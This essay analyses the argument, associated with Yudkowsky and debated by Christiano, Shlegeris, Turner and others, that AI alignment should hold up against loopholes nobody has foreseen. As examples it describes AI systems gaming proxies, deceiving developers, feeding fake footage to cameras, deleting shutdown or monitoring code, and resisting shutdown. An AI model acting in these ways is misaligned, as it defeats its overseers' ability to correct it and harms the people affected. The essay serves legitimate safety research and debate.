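# Unknown unknowns as a reason to design AI alignment against any loophole

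## The argument and the terms it uses

AI alignment is research on making AI systems do what their designers intend. Designers cannot give a machine their intentions directly, so they give it a proxy, which is a measurable goal or score that stands in for what they want. Proxies tend to contain exploits, or loopholes, which are actions that satisfy the stated goal, test or rule but defeat its purpose. When an AI system uses an exploit in its goal or score, researchers call it specification gaming, or reward hacking if the score is a training reward.

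Some alignment researchers, most prominently Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that designers cannot list every exploit in advance, especially for an AI that will later become more capable. They conclude that a design has to stay safe against any exploit, including ones nobody has thought of. They want worst-case robustness, which means staying safe under every input or plan in a stated class, not just typical ones. They argue against the practice, common in most engineering, of testing a design, fixing what breaks, and testing again.

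### Unknown unknowns and listed risks

*Diagnosing Unforeseeable Uncertainty in a New Venture* (Loch, Solt and Bailey, 2006) carefully defines "unknown unknowns", a phrase engineers in aerospace and nuclear power had used for decades. A roulette player faces risk, because the possible outcomes and their odds are both known. Someone who knows the possible outcomes but not the odds faces ambiguity. Both are listed risks, because they can be entered in a table, even if the probability is a guess. An unknown unknown is missing from the table. In the paper's model, a project's result depends on N influences, but the team knows only n of them and treats the rest as constants without noticing that this is an assumption.

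Their engineering example is Circored, a plant for turning ore into iron that an American and a German company built in Trinidad between 1997 and 1999. The builders carefully managed the risks they had listed, but the process was new, and scaling it up from the laboratory caused problems that nobody had listed. Dust circulated where it should not have, and material stuck to the pipe walls. Stabilizing the plant took two years of trial and error.

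The builders could have known that scaling up a new process was risky, even though they could not have predicted that dust would be the problem. Loch and colleagues think that teams in general can diagnose where their knowledge has gaps without knowing what will emerge from them, though their evidence is a case study of a single start-up. Trial and error worked at Circored because the plant survived its failures. The other remedy Loch and colleagues recommend, running several approaches in parallel and keeping the best, also requires that failures be survivable. The argument about AI concerns cases where they are not.

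### The argument in steps

1. Designers miss some of the exploits in the proxies they write.
2. A capable optimizer, meaning a system that searches widely for whatever scores highest, finds exploits that its designers missed.
3. Capability gains, which are increases in what an AI knows or can do, open options that no earlier test included.
4. Some failures are irreversible, so designers get no chance to learn from them.
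5. Therefore only a design that holds against any exploit is adequate.

Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* gives a good example of how an optimizer could find a solution its designer did not foresee (Arbital is an online reference work on alignment theory, written largely by Yudkowsky). In 2009 the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize the gain in compression of its sensory data, meaning how much more briefly it can describe its observations as it learns. He expected such an AI to do science and make art. In the question session, Yudkowsky suggested that it would instead build devices that encrypt long, regular strings of ones and zeros and then reveal the key. Encrypted data look random and hardly compress, but with the key they compress to almost nothing, so the AI would achieve an enormous gain while learning nothing of interest.

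Let U be the proxy and V be what the designer values. The designer considers a set of plans, finds that plan π₁ has the highest expected U, sees that π₁ is also good by the standard of V, and approves U as a goal. The AI searches a different set, which contains π₁ but also a plan π₀ that the designer never considered, with E[U | π₀] > E[U | π₁]. The AI picks π₀, which could be terrible by the standard of V. Approving U therefore commits the designer to a claim about every plan within the AI's reach, including those the designer never thought of. The Schmidhuber story is decent evidence that an expert can overlook an exploit in his own proposal, but because it is a thought experiment, it is not evidence about what real AI systems find.

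The claim about capability gains has the same structure. The plans open to the AI during development correspond to the plans the designer considered, and the plans open to it after it becomes more capable correspond to the plans the AI searches. Good behavior in development is then evidence only about the smaller set. On this view, a patch, meaning a fix that blocks one observed exploit, does not help much. If the AI's criterion ranks some action highest and the designer penalizes that action, the next-highest option may be a very similar action that just escapes the penalty, as Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains. Yudkowsky likewise argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect disaster, that problems may be absent at safe levels of capability, or may return after a first patch has suppressed them.

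He also guesses at timing. One problem that arrives late is that an AI may learn to look well-behaved in order to deceive its developers. If this problem falls in the middle of the order in which alignment problems appear, around half of them will first appear in systems that have already begun to hide things. He makes clear that he uses this figure only because he has no better information, so it shouldn't carry much weight.

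Yudkowsky describes the problem of irreversibility with the phrase "first critical try". Developers can learn from weak systems, but once a system is powerful enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned, they cannot learn from that mistake. A failure can also be hard to reverse because nobody notices it in time. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gives the example of leaded gasoline. Engines ran more smoothly on it, and laboratory tests could not have revealed the harm, which took decades of large-scale use to show. Wentworth also objects more generally that developers do not learn which questions to ask by testing and fixing.

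This is also where informed people disagree most directly. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence and that detection matters more than prevention. He warns that he has left out the hedges. If he is right, an AI failure would be more like Circored than like a first critical try, and the case for ordinary testing and fixing would apply again.

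### Which parts are fact and which part is policy

The first four steps are empirical. Researchers can count how often designers miss exploits and run experiments to see whether optimizers find them. Capability gains add options almost by definition, but whether those options include a harmful one that also scores higher is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between systems. Irreversibility is also an empirical matter, but it is hard to test because the experiment could itself cause irreversible harm.

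The conclusion is a policy choice. By themselves, the premises support only a narrower policy, that safety should not depend on having a complete list of exploits. The case for worst-case robustness also requires that it be attainable without unacceptable sacrifices and that no less demanding approach would be enough.

People make two claims about worst-case robustness. The strong claim is that nothing less is adequate. The weak claim is that it is one useful standard among several, worth judging designs against even if none fully meets it.

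Arbital's *AI safety mindset* comes close to the strong claim. Where failure is catastrophic and developers cannot wait for things to break, it recommends fixing every "exotic" failure scenario, on the grounds that each one reveals a fault in the underlying design. It also acknowledges that systems built to this standard sometimes fail. Yudkowsky denies that he is asking for proof or certainty. In *AGI Ruin* he writes that he would accept a powerful and useful AI with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people, and that he does not care which method produces it. This requirement is so low that a defender of the strong claim cannot simply appeal to the size of the stakes, and has to show that less demanding methods would fail to meet it.

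A commenter on the Arbital article argues that working on exotic failures takes researchers' time away from more ordinary ones, such as a safety method that nobody adopts because it makes AI systems a hundred times more expensive to run. An exotic failure therefore deserves priority only if it is more likely or easier to fix than the ordinary one, or if ignoring it guarantees failure. This argument seems right, and it favors the weak claim.

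The premises are compatible with more than one remedy. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022), alignment researcher Evan Hubinger starts from almost the same premises. He doubts that humanity can get almost anything right on the first try, because of unknown unknowns. He concludes that developers need tools for seeing inside a model during training, so that they no longer have to get it right on the first try. He wants to restore the feedback loop that the argument assumes is missing. His plan still uses worst-case reasoning at a later stage, because he thinks the tools must eventually show that no part of a model is dangerous, which is much harder than showing that one part is safe.

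The words "any exploit" are also somewhat vague. Worst-case robustness is always relative to a threat model, a stated list of what an attacker or optimizer can do. Cryptographers, for instance, usually assume an attacker whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Conjecture's *epistemological vigilance for alignment* points out that alignment researchers have no comparable bound on what a future AI could work out or do. They can pick a bound and risk picking it too low, or they can do without one, as Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* does by supposing an AI with unlimited power. The strong claim has no definite meaning until its defender chooses one of these options.

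The three main alternatives to worst-case design are safety margins, redundancy and stress-testing. A safety margin is extra strength, or extra distance from a limit, that allows for errors in the estimate of risk. Redundancy means using several safeguards so that one can fail without disaster. It works unless there is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. Stress-testing means trying to make a system fail before anyone relies on it.

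### Six reasons for assuming the worst

People who make the unknown-unknowns argument often hear that their scenarios are far-fetched. How they should answer depends on why they assumed the worst. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, listed six possible reasons in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), after noticing that he had been mixing up two of them.

The reason closest to the core of the argument is that something is optimizing against you. Shlegeris imagines ten smart people checking the proposals of an unaligned AI for hidden traps, and expects the AI to find a trap that they miss. It is no comfort here that only a tiny fraction of possible actions are disastrous. The right answer to "far-fetched" is that the action is indeed strange, but a powerful search is selecting for actions like it. An objector then has to show that there is no such search, or that harmful actions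 are absent or too hard to find. (Critics suspect that this answer is available whatever happens, which would make the argument unfalsifiable.)

That case is easily confused with one in which most of the available options are bad and a process with no hostile aim picks among them. Shlegeris sees the training of a neural network as the second kind. The training algorithm isn't trying to produce a dangerous model, so if half the models it might find are aligned, the developers have a fifty percent chance of getting an aligned one. Bad models matter only in proportion to how common they are. Someone who calls this kind of scenario far-fetched is therefore making a factual claim about how common bad models are, and the two sides should argue about that. Anyone making the unknown-unknowns argument needs to keep the two cases separate, because an AI that searches for loopholes may well find a rare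 one, while a training run that isn't searching for them probably won't.

The planning fallacy, which Shlegeris credits to his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, is the observation that people's plans are too optimistic. It lends some support to the claim that designers miss exploits. Shlegeris does not say how someone citing the fallacy should answer the objection "far-fetched", but presumably they would point to the record of similar plans.

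Another reason is that small risks add up. Shlegeris doubts that a terrorist will infiltrate the workers who label an AI's training data and poison it, but he thinks there are probably a hundred scenarios about as plausible. If each had an independent one percent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be about 63 percent. So the poisoning scenario is worth preventing even though it probably won't happen. This reason supports the unknown-unknowns argument less than it might seem to, because preventing scenarios one at a time only covers those someone has already listed.

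Marginal impact is a reason for choosing where to spend effort. Suppose the chance of success follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped function of how far alignment progress exceeds the difficulty of the problem. The slope of that curve is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This product is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.01 when p is 1 or 99 percent, so the same small amount of progress raises the chance of success about 25 times as much at even odds. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely should therefore work on worlds that are worse than they expect, even though those worlds are improbable. Someone who thinks disaster is likely should plan for better worlds than they expect. Wentworth's essay makes a related argument that humanity probably survives anyway in worlds where testing and fixing works, so researchers should concentrate on the worlds where it doesn't. That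 argument is about priorities and gives no reason to think such worlds are likely.

Shlegeris's remaining reason is generality. A solution that works under pessimistic assumptions also works under milder ones, but the reverse does not always hold. For example, researchers developing one training method assumed they would have no tools for reading a model's internals because they wanted a method that would work without them, though they did not believe the assumption. Researchers with this reason can answer the objection that an assumption is far-fetched by agreeing, and keep working on the hard version of the problem until someone shows that it is impossible.

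Mary Phuong, who commented on a draft, suggested separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to concentrate on the cases where they do. The strong claim requires an answer to the first question. Generality and marginal impact bear only on the second, so they can support only the weak claim.

### Christiano's version of the worst case

In *My research methodology* (2021), the theoretical alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI "egregiously misaligned" if it strategically deceives its developers and resists correction. Most techniques for preventing this depend on poorly understood facts about what neural networks learn, how they generalize and how they change as they grow. Christiano's research program aims for generality, meaning an algorithm that works however those facts turn out. He proposes an algorithm, looks for any plausible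 story in which it leads to egregious misalignment, and revises or replaces it when he finds one.

One of Christiano's examples is an AI that predicts what its cameras will show if it follows a given plan. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans whose videos would get high ratings. If the AI understands the world better than the raters do, some plans will secretly take control of the cameras and feed them false footage that looks better than any real future, and the search will pick one of those plans. Christiano thinks this is likely to happen eventually, though far from certain. He still rejects the algorithm, because he needs only a plausible story of how it could fail.

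The approach is attractive in practice because thinking of one way for an algorithm to fail is often easier than working out how it will behave in general. Christiano put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25 to 50 percent. His worst case protects a design against facts that nobody has established yet, such as how a larger network will generalize. But it covers only the failure stories that people think of, so a failure that nobody can imagine would be missed, however long people searched. Christiano does not expect a literal proof of safety, and one of his reasons for doing experiments alongside the theory is that they might reveal unknown unknowns.

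## The omnipotence test: designing for an AI with unlimited power

Yudkowsky's version of worst-case robustness sets no limit on the AI's power. In 2016 he proposed the omnipotence test on Arbital. The test is to consider what an AI would do if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. If it would do something catastrophic, its designers should treat this as a bug, even if they are sure that the AI will never have such power.

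An AI passes the test if it uses unlimited power well or if it fails safely, for instance by detecting that something strange has happened, saving its state to disk and stopping. Yudkowsky accepts that failing safely may be the best any design can do.

He sets no limit because designers can't be very confident about how much an advanced AI can do, or how fast. If the AI behaves well only because it lacks some fact or option, its safety depends on the designers' guess about what it lacks.

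He compares this to rocket software. Suppose NASA found that its code would crash and the engines would explode if four planets lined up. The engineers would fix the code even if no such alignment was due for a hundred years, because the crash shows that the program handles some general case wrongly.

This is a fair comparison for software, where engineers know what the program should do and can usually correct it easily. It works less well for the rest of the rocket, because engineers build that for a certain range of winds and temperatures and don't launch outside it. Much of the dispute about the test is over whether an AI's good behavior is more like the software or the rest of the rocket. Planets line up by chance, while an AI that would score higher in some dangerous situation may look for ways to create it, and this difference favors Yudkowsky's view.

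### Two design rules and a second line of defense

Yudkowsky draws two rules from the test. One is that an AI should detect when it gains a capability that nobody has checked, then pause and wait for approval, even if no sharp gain has happened before. A plan for developers to watch for unexpected gains and press a pause button would work only if no gain came faster than a person could react.

The other rule is to allow only approved kinds of plan, and to extend the list of approved kinds cautiously. A new option then stays off limits until somebody adds it to the list, whereas banning only the known bad plans would permit every new option by default.

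He also counts it as a bug if an AI searches for a way around a safeguard, even when the search is sure to find nothing. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* gives the reason. Designers who rely on the search failing are betting that they have thought of every kind of strategy the AI might consider. An AI with no network connection might, for example, send out radio signals by varying how it uses its memory. Blocking that route gives little reassurance, because designers can only list routes they have already thought of.

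Yudkowsky still wants barriers, but as a second line of defense. He says designers should first assume that every barrier will fail and build an AI that is safe without them. Then they should assume that this design has failed and add barriers, such as a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) around the hardware. Nuclear plants have a concrete containment shell for the same reason, even though their reactors are designed not to melt down. When adding these barriers, designers may assume that the AI has realistic rather than unlimited power and cannot break the laws of physics.

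### Why good behavior in testing may not last

The test would matter less if developers could learn from a weak AI how a stronger version would behave. Arbital's *Context disaster* explains why this is difficult. Someone who draws balls at random from a barrel can estimate what the next ball will be like, but can't use those draws to predict what will come out of a second barrel. An AI in development is like the first barrel, and the same AI after a capability gain is like the second.

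The barrels may still be similar, in which case the tests are informative. Yudkowsky accepts that he needs particular reasons to expect a difference, since the mere possibility of one isn't enough. Logic doesn't rule out a change in the mass of the electron next January, for example, but nobody expects it.

His main reason is "more options, more problems", which he states as a set of inequalities. As before, U is the AI's goal and V is what people value, with zero now standing for never running the AI at all. During development the AI chooses from a small set of plans and picks π₁, which has the highest expected U. After a capability gain it chooses from a larger set and picks π₀. The problem occurs when

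E_people[V | π₁] > 0 and E_AI[V | π₁] > 0, but later E_AI[V | π₀] < 0.

During development, people and the AI both correctly expect π₁ to be beneficial. Later the AI picks a plan that it expects to leave people worse off than if they had never run the AI. The goal U stays the same throughout, and nobody deceives anybody.

A different problem arises if the middle inequality points the other way, so that the AI already expects its present course to end badly for people while they expect it to end well. This is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a treacherous turn. The AI behaves well because its developers would otherwise correct it, and it stops when they no longer can. (The philosopher John Danaher objected that no amount of testing could then rule such a turn out.)

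Some failures fit neither description. For example, an AI might reason sensibly until it is clever enough to consider very unlikely theories with enormous stakes, and then base all its decisions on those. Or a more powerful AI might model people in such detail that the models could suffer. A list of approved plans would not prevent that suffering, because it would happen while the AI is still thinking.

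"More options, more problems" describes the same flaw as the "unforeseen maximum" in Schmidhuber's proposal, except that the tests fall short instead of the designer's imagination. It also applies to goals that an AI picks up in training, even if nobody wrote a bad formula. Arbital suggests that designers overlook such plans because people trying to think of ways to reach a goal mostly come up with normal ones that they would like, and the strange alternatives don't occur to them. This is plausible, though the article supports it only with the Schmidhuber story.

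### A worked example

Suppose a company uses an AI to handle complaints. The proxy U is the number of complaints closed per day. V is the real benefit to the company and its customers, and is zero if the company doesn't use the AI. At first the AI can only draft answers, which employees check and send. Later the company gives it access to the complaints database, and then to email. All the numbers are invented.

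| Plan | Available | U | V | U after the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft a stock answer | from the start | 30 | 5 | 30 |
| Read the customer's records, then draft an answer | from the start | 50 | 40 | 50 |
| Ask the customer for details, then draft an answer | from the start | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Close complaints without answering them | with database access | 900 | −60 | −100 |
| Send an automatic thank-you note and close the complaint | with email access | 880 | −55 | 880 |

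At the start, the AI reads the records and drafts answers because that plan has the highest score, 50. It is also the best of the three plans for the company. The proxy wrongly ranks stock answers above asking for details, but neither of those plans scores highest, so the mistake has no effect and testing does not reveal it.

Once the AI has access to the database, it can close complaints without answering them. It does so because this scores 900 and reading records scores 50, and V falls from 40 to −60. The company notices and adds a patch that takes 1,000 points off the day's score if the AI closes any complaint without a reply. The bad plan now scores −100, so the AI goes back to reading records, and the patch seems to the company to have worked.

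Then the AI gets access to email. A thank-you note counts as a reply, so the penalty doesn't apply, and the AI picks a plan almost identical to the one the company blocked and almost as harmful.

A list of approved plans that contained only the three kinds of drafting would have prevented both failures. It would also have blocked useful new plans, such as automatically refunding customers who had paid twice, until somebody approved them. An approved kind of plan can also contain exploits. For example, an AI allowed to draft answers to customers could write ones that mislead them into dropping their complaints.

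The pause rule would have stopped the AI when it first got access to the database, giving employees time to review the new capability for exploits. But if it doesn't occur to them that the AI might close complaints unanswered, they will approve the capability.

The example assumes that the AI compares all available plans and picks the one with the highest score. Researchers disagree about whether trained AI systems work this way.

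### When patches fail

Arbital's *Patch resistance* calls a problem "patch-resistant" if it tends to come back in another form after a simple fix. Some problems resist patches because they involve behavior that is useful for almost any goal. Suppose developers want a shutdown button to work, but the AI deletes the shutdown code because it achieves more of its goal if it keeps running. If they penalize deleting the code, the AI writes a program that restarts it after each shutdown. If they also penalize restarting, it builds another system to carry on its work while it is off. Each patch removes one way of staying active but leaves the AI's reason for staying active in place.

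The other source is that what people want is complicated. If developers tell an AI to make people smile, it may propose pinning people's lips into smiles. If they change the goal to producing the brain states behind real smiles, it may propose heroin. If they then exclude drugs, it may propose genetic changes that make the body produce its own opiates.

The prediction that patched problems will come back depends on three conditions, which Arbital sets out in its article on the nearest unblocked strategy. First, the AI must be searching for whatever meets some criterion, so that a close neighbor of the blocked plan is also attractive. Second, there must be too many neighbors for anyone to list. In tic-tac-toe, designers can forbid the center square and check every other square, so a patch is safe. Third, the designers must be unable to specify exactly what they want. Chess is too complicated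 for anyone to list the good moves, but the rules define a win precisely, so nobody needs to keep patching a chess program's definition of winning. Handling complaints clearly meets the last two conditions, but whether it meets the first depends on how the AI works.

A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* gives an old practical example: Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that devised strategies for a naval wargame. Several times, after a rule change blocked one strategy, the program found another close to it.

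The essay, by the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong, suggests a solution. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase. Its owners forbid breaking white vases, so it breaks a blue one, and so on through the colors. The robot could instead treat each ban as an example and learn a general rule against breaking vases. Armstrong hopes that an AI could generalize from bans on vacuuming the cat and bleaching paintings to a rule against imprisoning children, but he leaves open whether it can.

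According to one comment, there is reason for optimism because neural networks tend to learn simple rules, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colors. Another comment points out that the simplest rule is sometimes wrong. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may fit the evidence better than any rule about what they value. So learning from patches should work when the intended rule is the simplest one that fits, but designers can't count on that.

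Christiano made a more basic objection in the comments on Arbital. He agreed that patches fail, but he took this as a reason to avoid designing systems that maximize a stated quantity, with penalties added to exclude bad solutions. He thought people were unlikely ever to build such a system because the approach looked hopeless. He preferred AI systems that do what people would approve of. Yudkowsky replied that these would also turn out to maximize something once somebody worked out the details. They disagreed here about which AI systems people will build, which a thought experiment can't settle.

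### Robustness to scale

Two years later, another alignment researcher, Scott Garrabrant, proposed a more general version of the idea in *Robustness to Scale* (2018). He asks whether a design still works, or at least fails gracefully, when the AI's capabilities change. He distinguishes three kinds of change.

Robustness to scaling up is similar to the omnipotence test. The designer imagines that the AI actually maximizes whatever it is optimizing for, and asks what would happen.

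Robustness to scaling down means that safety does not depend on the AI being good enough. Garrabrant imagines an AI that predicts what people would approve of and does only that. It is safe if its predictions are perfect, but if they are slightly wrong and it builds many predictions on one another, the errors may multiply until it pursues something close to a random goal. Such an AI could pass the omnipotence test and still be dangerous at every level of ability it is ever likely to have. Checking a design at its present level and at unlimited power is therefore not enough, because it may fail somewhere in between. Designers can easily miss this. In Conjecture's *Robustness to Scaling Down* (2022), a researcher says they had not seen the value of this kind of robustness until quite recently.

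Robustness to relative scale concerns the balance between parts of a system. If one part suggests plans and another checks them, and the first improves faster, it may find plans that exploit the checker's weaknesses. This can happen even if the whole system is not especially powerful.

Garrabrant is very worried about proposals that lack this robustness, partly because he expects large capability gains to come quickly. But he also thinks robustness to scale is very hard to achieve, so developers may have to rely on systems without much of it and take care not to push them too far. He asks only that they do so knowingly. One commenter, drawing on the study of complex systems, doubts that even designs that look robust would hold at every scale, because most such properties hold only across a limited range.

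### Could a useful AI pass?

An AI that always shuts itself down would pass the omnipotence test. Designing a useful AI that passes is harder, and Yudkowsky has not described one.

The shutdown button shows why this is hard. Designers would have to make sure that the AI favors having the button and stops when somebody presses it, without trying to influence whether it is pressed or arranging for anything else to happen afterwards. Fixing one problem tends to create another. For example, an AI that accepts shutdown whenever people want it gains a reason to keep them from wanting it. A clever enough AI that searches for ways to fetch coffee will also search for ways to avoid being switched off, since it can't fetch coffee after that. Arbital describes how to stop a useful search from setting off a harmful one as "a major open problem".

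Pausing an AI after a capability gain requires detecting the gain. It is easy to detect that an AI has been given access to a database, but much harder to detect that it has gradually become better at planning. The pause also has to keep working as the AI improves. *Context disaster* gives the example of code that detects bad thoughts and suspends the AI. The code works in every test, but a more advanced version of the AI later works out that the code can only lower its score, and deletes it. The pause rule could fail in the same way, unless the designers have already solved the shutdown problem.

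The test may even be harder than the problem it is supposed to help with. Wentworth's *Infinite Data/Compute Arguments in Alignment* (2020) defends a practice that looks similar, asking which alignment problems would remain if designers had unlimited computing power and data. Those are probably the hard ones. But Wentworth gives the extra resources to the designers, who can decline to use them, so his version of the problem is never harder than the real one. In the omnipotence test, the AI gets the extra power whether or not the designers want it to, so they may spend years on a fault that could never show up in a real system.

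In a 2019 discussion of *Useful does not mean secure*, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed that a safety method that does not depend on limits to the AI's power would be good to have, all else being equal. But he expected it to take a lot more time and effort, which was his main concern. Whether the world has that time is an empirical question, and if advanced AI would reduce other dangers, delay would prolong them.

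The philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposes a less demanding standard in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). He calls an input dangerous if it gives an AI the option of going rogue, and argues that the AI has to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it actually meets. He concedes that this leaves some of the standard worries unanswered. The standard is much more attainable because most of what an omnipotent AI could do will never be open to a real one. This leaves fewer unknown unknowns, but developers still have to know how the AI will behave on dangerous inputs they did not foresee.

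On the evidence so far, the objection is a good reason not to require that an AI pass the test before anyone uses it, but a much weaker reason not to use the test to find faults. A designer who learns that an AI is safe only while it can't send email has learned something useful, even if the designer then blocks its email.

### Can developers limit an AI's power instead?

No real AI will be omnipotent. *The Power of Intelligence* defines a superintelligence as something with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that must still obey the laws of physics. But those laws don't give developers a limit they can use, because nobody knows how much an extremely capable AI could do within them.

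Christiano suggested a more practical limit in the comments on the omnipotence test. He asked whether an AI made up of many subsystems would have to stay safe if one of them became omniscient and the others did not. He thought this an ambitious demand, and he expected the AI systems that design new ones to notice if large gaps in power were opening up. He also did not accept that a design which fails at a large gap is suspect at a small one, because designers can say fairly precisely how small the gap has to be. The reply was that a system should detect when one part gets too far ahead, and stop. If such a detector takes little effort to build, it is worth having even if Christiano is right.

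A commenter on Garrabrant's essay gave an example of a limit that seems safe to assume, which is that one more training step won't make a model much better. But if a model is learning both sides of a game in which each side has a different task, a small step might improve it much more at one side than at the other. That could matter in a system that both proposes and checks plans.

Developers can also limit what an AI may do. Kolter, a computer scientist, argues in *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* that few labs are trying to give their systems full autonomy, and that developers want guard rails around the actions most agents can take. This closely resembles Yudkowsky's rule about approved plans. The main difference is that guard rails usually restrain an AI from outside, while Yudkowsky wants an AI that would behave no worse without them. Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*,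 thinks such limits are most promising for systems short of superintelligence, because a superintelligence might find strategies that people couldn't think of or recognize.

Any limit also has to hold for as long as developers rely on it, so it matters how fast capabilities can grow. Yudkowsky's favorite evidence is AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind. Starting from scratch, it surpassed in less than a day what people had learned about Go over centuries. This shows that fast gains are possible, but Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so the program could learn by playing against itself as fast as its hardware allowed. Abilities that require slow experience of the outside world may not grow as quickly. Yudkowsky answers that even a year would leave too little time to prepare.

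Shah was more hopeful. He expected AI systems to fail first in ways that people survive, which would show researchers what to look for. He also thought that an AI which ruthlessly pursued a simple goal would keep violating common sense, and would be useless long before it reached human level. But all this assumed gradual progress, and he said he would be much less optimistic if he came to expect sudden jumps in capabilities. Developers who rely on a limit therefore also assume that the AI won't gain more capability between tests than the limit allows for. They can measure those gains if their tests bring out everything the AI can do.

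## The diamond-making agent: does a capable agent search for loopholes?

The omnipotence test and the warnings about patches assume that an AI searches for whatever scores highest. The second step of the argument for worst-case design, that a capable optimizer finds exploits its designers missed, makes the same assumption. In 2023, members of LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers publish, debated whether a capable agent would search this way. Their main example was an AI trained to make diamonds.

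The developers reward the agent whenever it obtains diamonds. During training it learns a value function, which takes a description of a situation and returns a number for how good it is. The value function doesn't distinguish diamonds from cheap fakes called "Liemonds", so it gives high scores to both. Nobody notices, because the agent has no way to make a Liemond in the training environment.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent's budget will pay for either 10 diamonds or 1,000 Liemonds. Let D and L be the numbers of diamonds and Liemonds that a plan produces. The developers want D, but the agent has learned to value S = D + L. In training L is always zero, so S equals D for every plan and no test there can distinguish them. In the outside world, the best honest plan gives S = 10 and the Liemond plan gives S = 1,000. This is another unforeseen maximum, but here the mistake is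 in the values the agent learned rather than in a formula somebody wrote.

### Why the agent might make Liemonds

The forum member who started the debate saw no adversary, since nothing malicious is trying to break the AI's values. Another member, who defended worst-case robustness, answered that the agent's own planning has the same effect as an adversary. Suppose the agent has one neural network that proposes actions, another that predicts their consequences, and a value function that scores the predicted results. The agent simulates many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the highest score. If the value function wrongly gives some outcome a huge score, this search will tend to find it. The agent is getting as many Liemonds as it can because it values them, without any malice or self-deception.

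The highest scores tend to be overestimates. The learned score of a plan p is S(p) = V(p) + e(p), where V is the plan's real value to the developers and e is the error. An agent that picks the highest S favors plans with large positive errors, and the more plans it compares, the more strongly it favors them. Decision theorists call this the optimizer's curse.

The curse isn't always serious. If all the plans are equally good and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the winning plan's error averages about 1.5 among 10 plans, 3.2 among 1,000 and 4.9 among a million. But the Liemond plan's error is 1,000, while the best honest plan scores only 10, so the Liemond plan wins once the search includes it. The defender's argument therefore depends on a few enormous errors, since many small ones would not be enough.

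Training removes some errors, because developers can correct the ones they see the agent exploit. But a new environment may allow a kind of Liemond that was impossible before. The defender also suspected that a habit of looking for such tricks would survive training. Suppose, as a guess, that the agent stumbles on a flaw about every 100 training steps and the value function takes about 50 steps to correct. For those 50 steps, training strengthens the habit of trying odd tricks. Afterwards, training stops rewarding that trick, but nothing has penalized the habit. The defender's main opponent (hereafter "the skeptic") replied that a habit that gains nothing overall will lose influence to habits that keep producing diamonds.

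The defender also argued from a human example. Someone who cares about saving lives may think of freezing people's heads so that a computer can run their minds later, even though everything this person learned about saving lives involved ordinary living bodies. This is good evidence that intelligent agents think of strange ways to satisfy their values. It is weaker evidence that they act on such ideas, since very few people arrange to have their heads frozen.

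### Why it might not

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, accepts much of this argument but draws a different conclusion. In 2022 he considered AI systems in which one part proposes plans and another grades them. If the first part's only goal is a high grade, it will look for plans that fool the grader, and Turner doesn't expect anyone to build a grader that can withstand this. He noticed that the task makes little difference, since a grader for planting flowers or moving a single strawberry would fail just as a grader for human values would. He took this as a sign that the design is at fault and that developers should build something else.

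Turner compares a child who cares about working hard and behaving well with one who cares only about what his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well. At first they act alike. As the second child gets cleverer, he notices quirks in his mother's judgment. For example, she has a crush on the gym teacher, so she gives slightly better ratings to plans that involve being near the gym teacher. Eventually he might discover that writing certain scribbles on a blackboard makes his model of her return a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. The first child has no reason to look for such scribbles, because scribbling on a blackboard isn't hard work. Turner thinks the first child could still turn out badly, but not for this reason.

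The skeptic in the forum debate applied the same idea to diamonds. Training strengthened whatever habits led to diamonds, such as studying geology or going to jewelers, but never a habit of looking for gaps in the agent's own idea of a diamond. When the agent wants to know how to get more diamonds, it consults books and people, which give it information about diamonds. Making Liemonds takes a different process, so the agent won't make them by accident. It could find the Liemond plan by asking its planner for the highest possible output of its value function, but it asks how to get diamonds. Similarly, a person who wants a million dollars doesn't usually look for ways to become convinced that they have it.

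The defender thought this comparison missed the point. An agent that deceives itself ends up without the money, and it can foresee that while planning. But an agent whose values don't distinguish counterfeit bills from real ones can foresee everything correctly and still choose to print counterfeits. The idea isn't hard to come up with, because an agent clever enough to think of opening a printing shop could also think of printing money.

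According to the skeptic, a search can be fairly strong without finding loopholes. Some strange patterns fool face recognizers, and a search through all possible images would find them. But if an image generator made 10,000 realistic pictures and a face recognizer picked the five with the highest scores, the skeptic would bet that all five still showed faces. The defender agreed, but pointed out that 10,000 samples is a limited search. If about one picture in a million fools the recognizer, choosing among 10,000 is fairly safe, but choosing among ten million is not. The amount of search a value function can withstand is therefore a matter of degree, with robustness to every input as the extreme case.

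Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, objects to treating the training process as an adversary. Training changes a network so that its outputs score better, but this doesn't by itself make the network want high scores. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was trained extensively to reduce its errors in predicting text. It doesn't behave as though it wants to make fewer errors, and it wouldn't choose to learn from the most predictable text if given the choice. People's brains likewise learn to predict what they will see, but people don't sit in dark rooms to make the predictions easy. This fits Shlegeris's view that training doesn't search for dangerous models, but it doesn't answer the defender's argument, which treats the agent's planning after training as the adversary.

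### The point of disagreement

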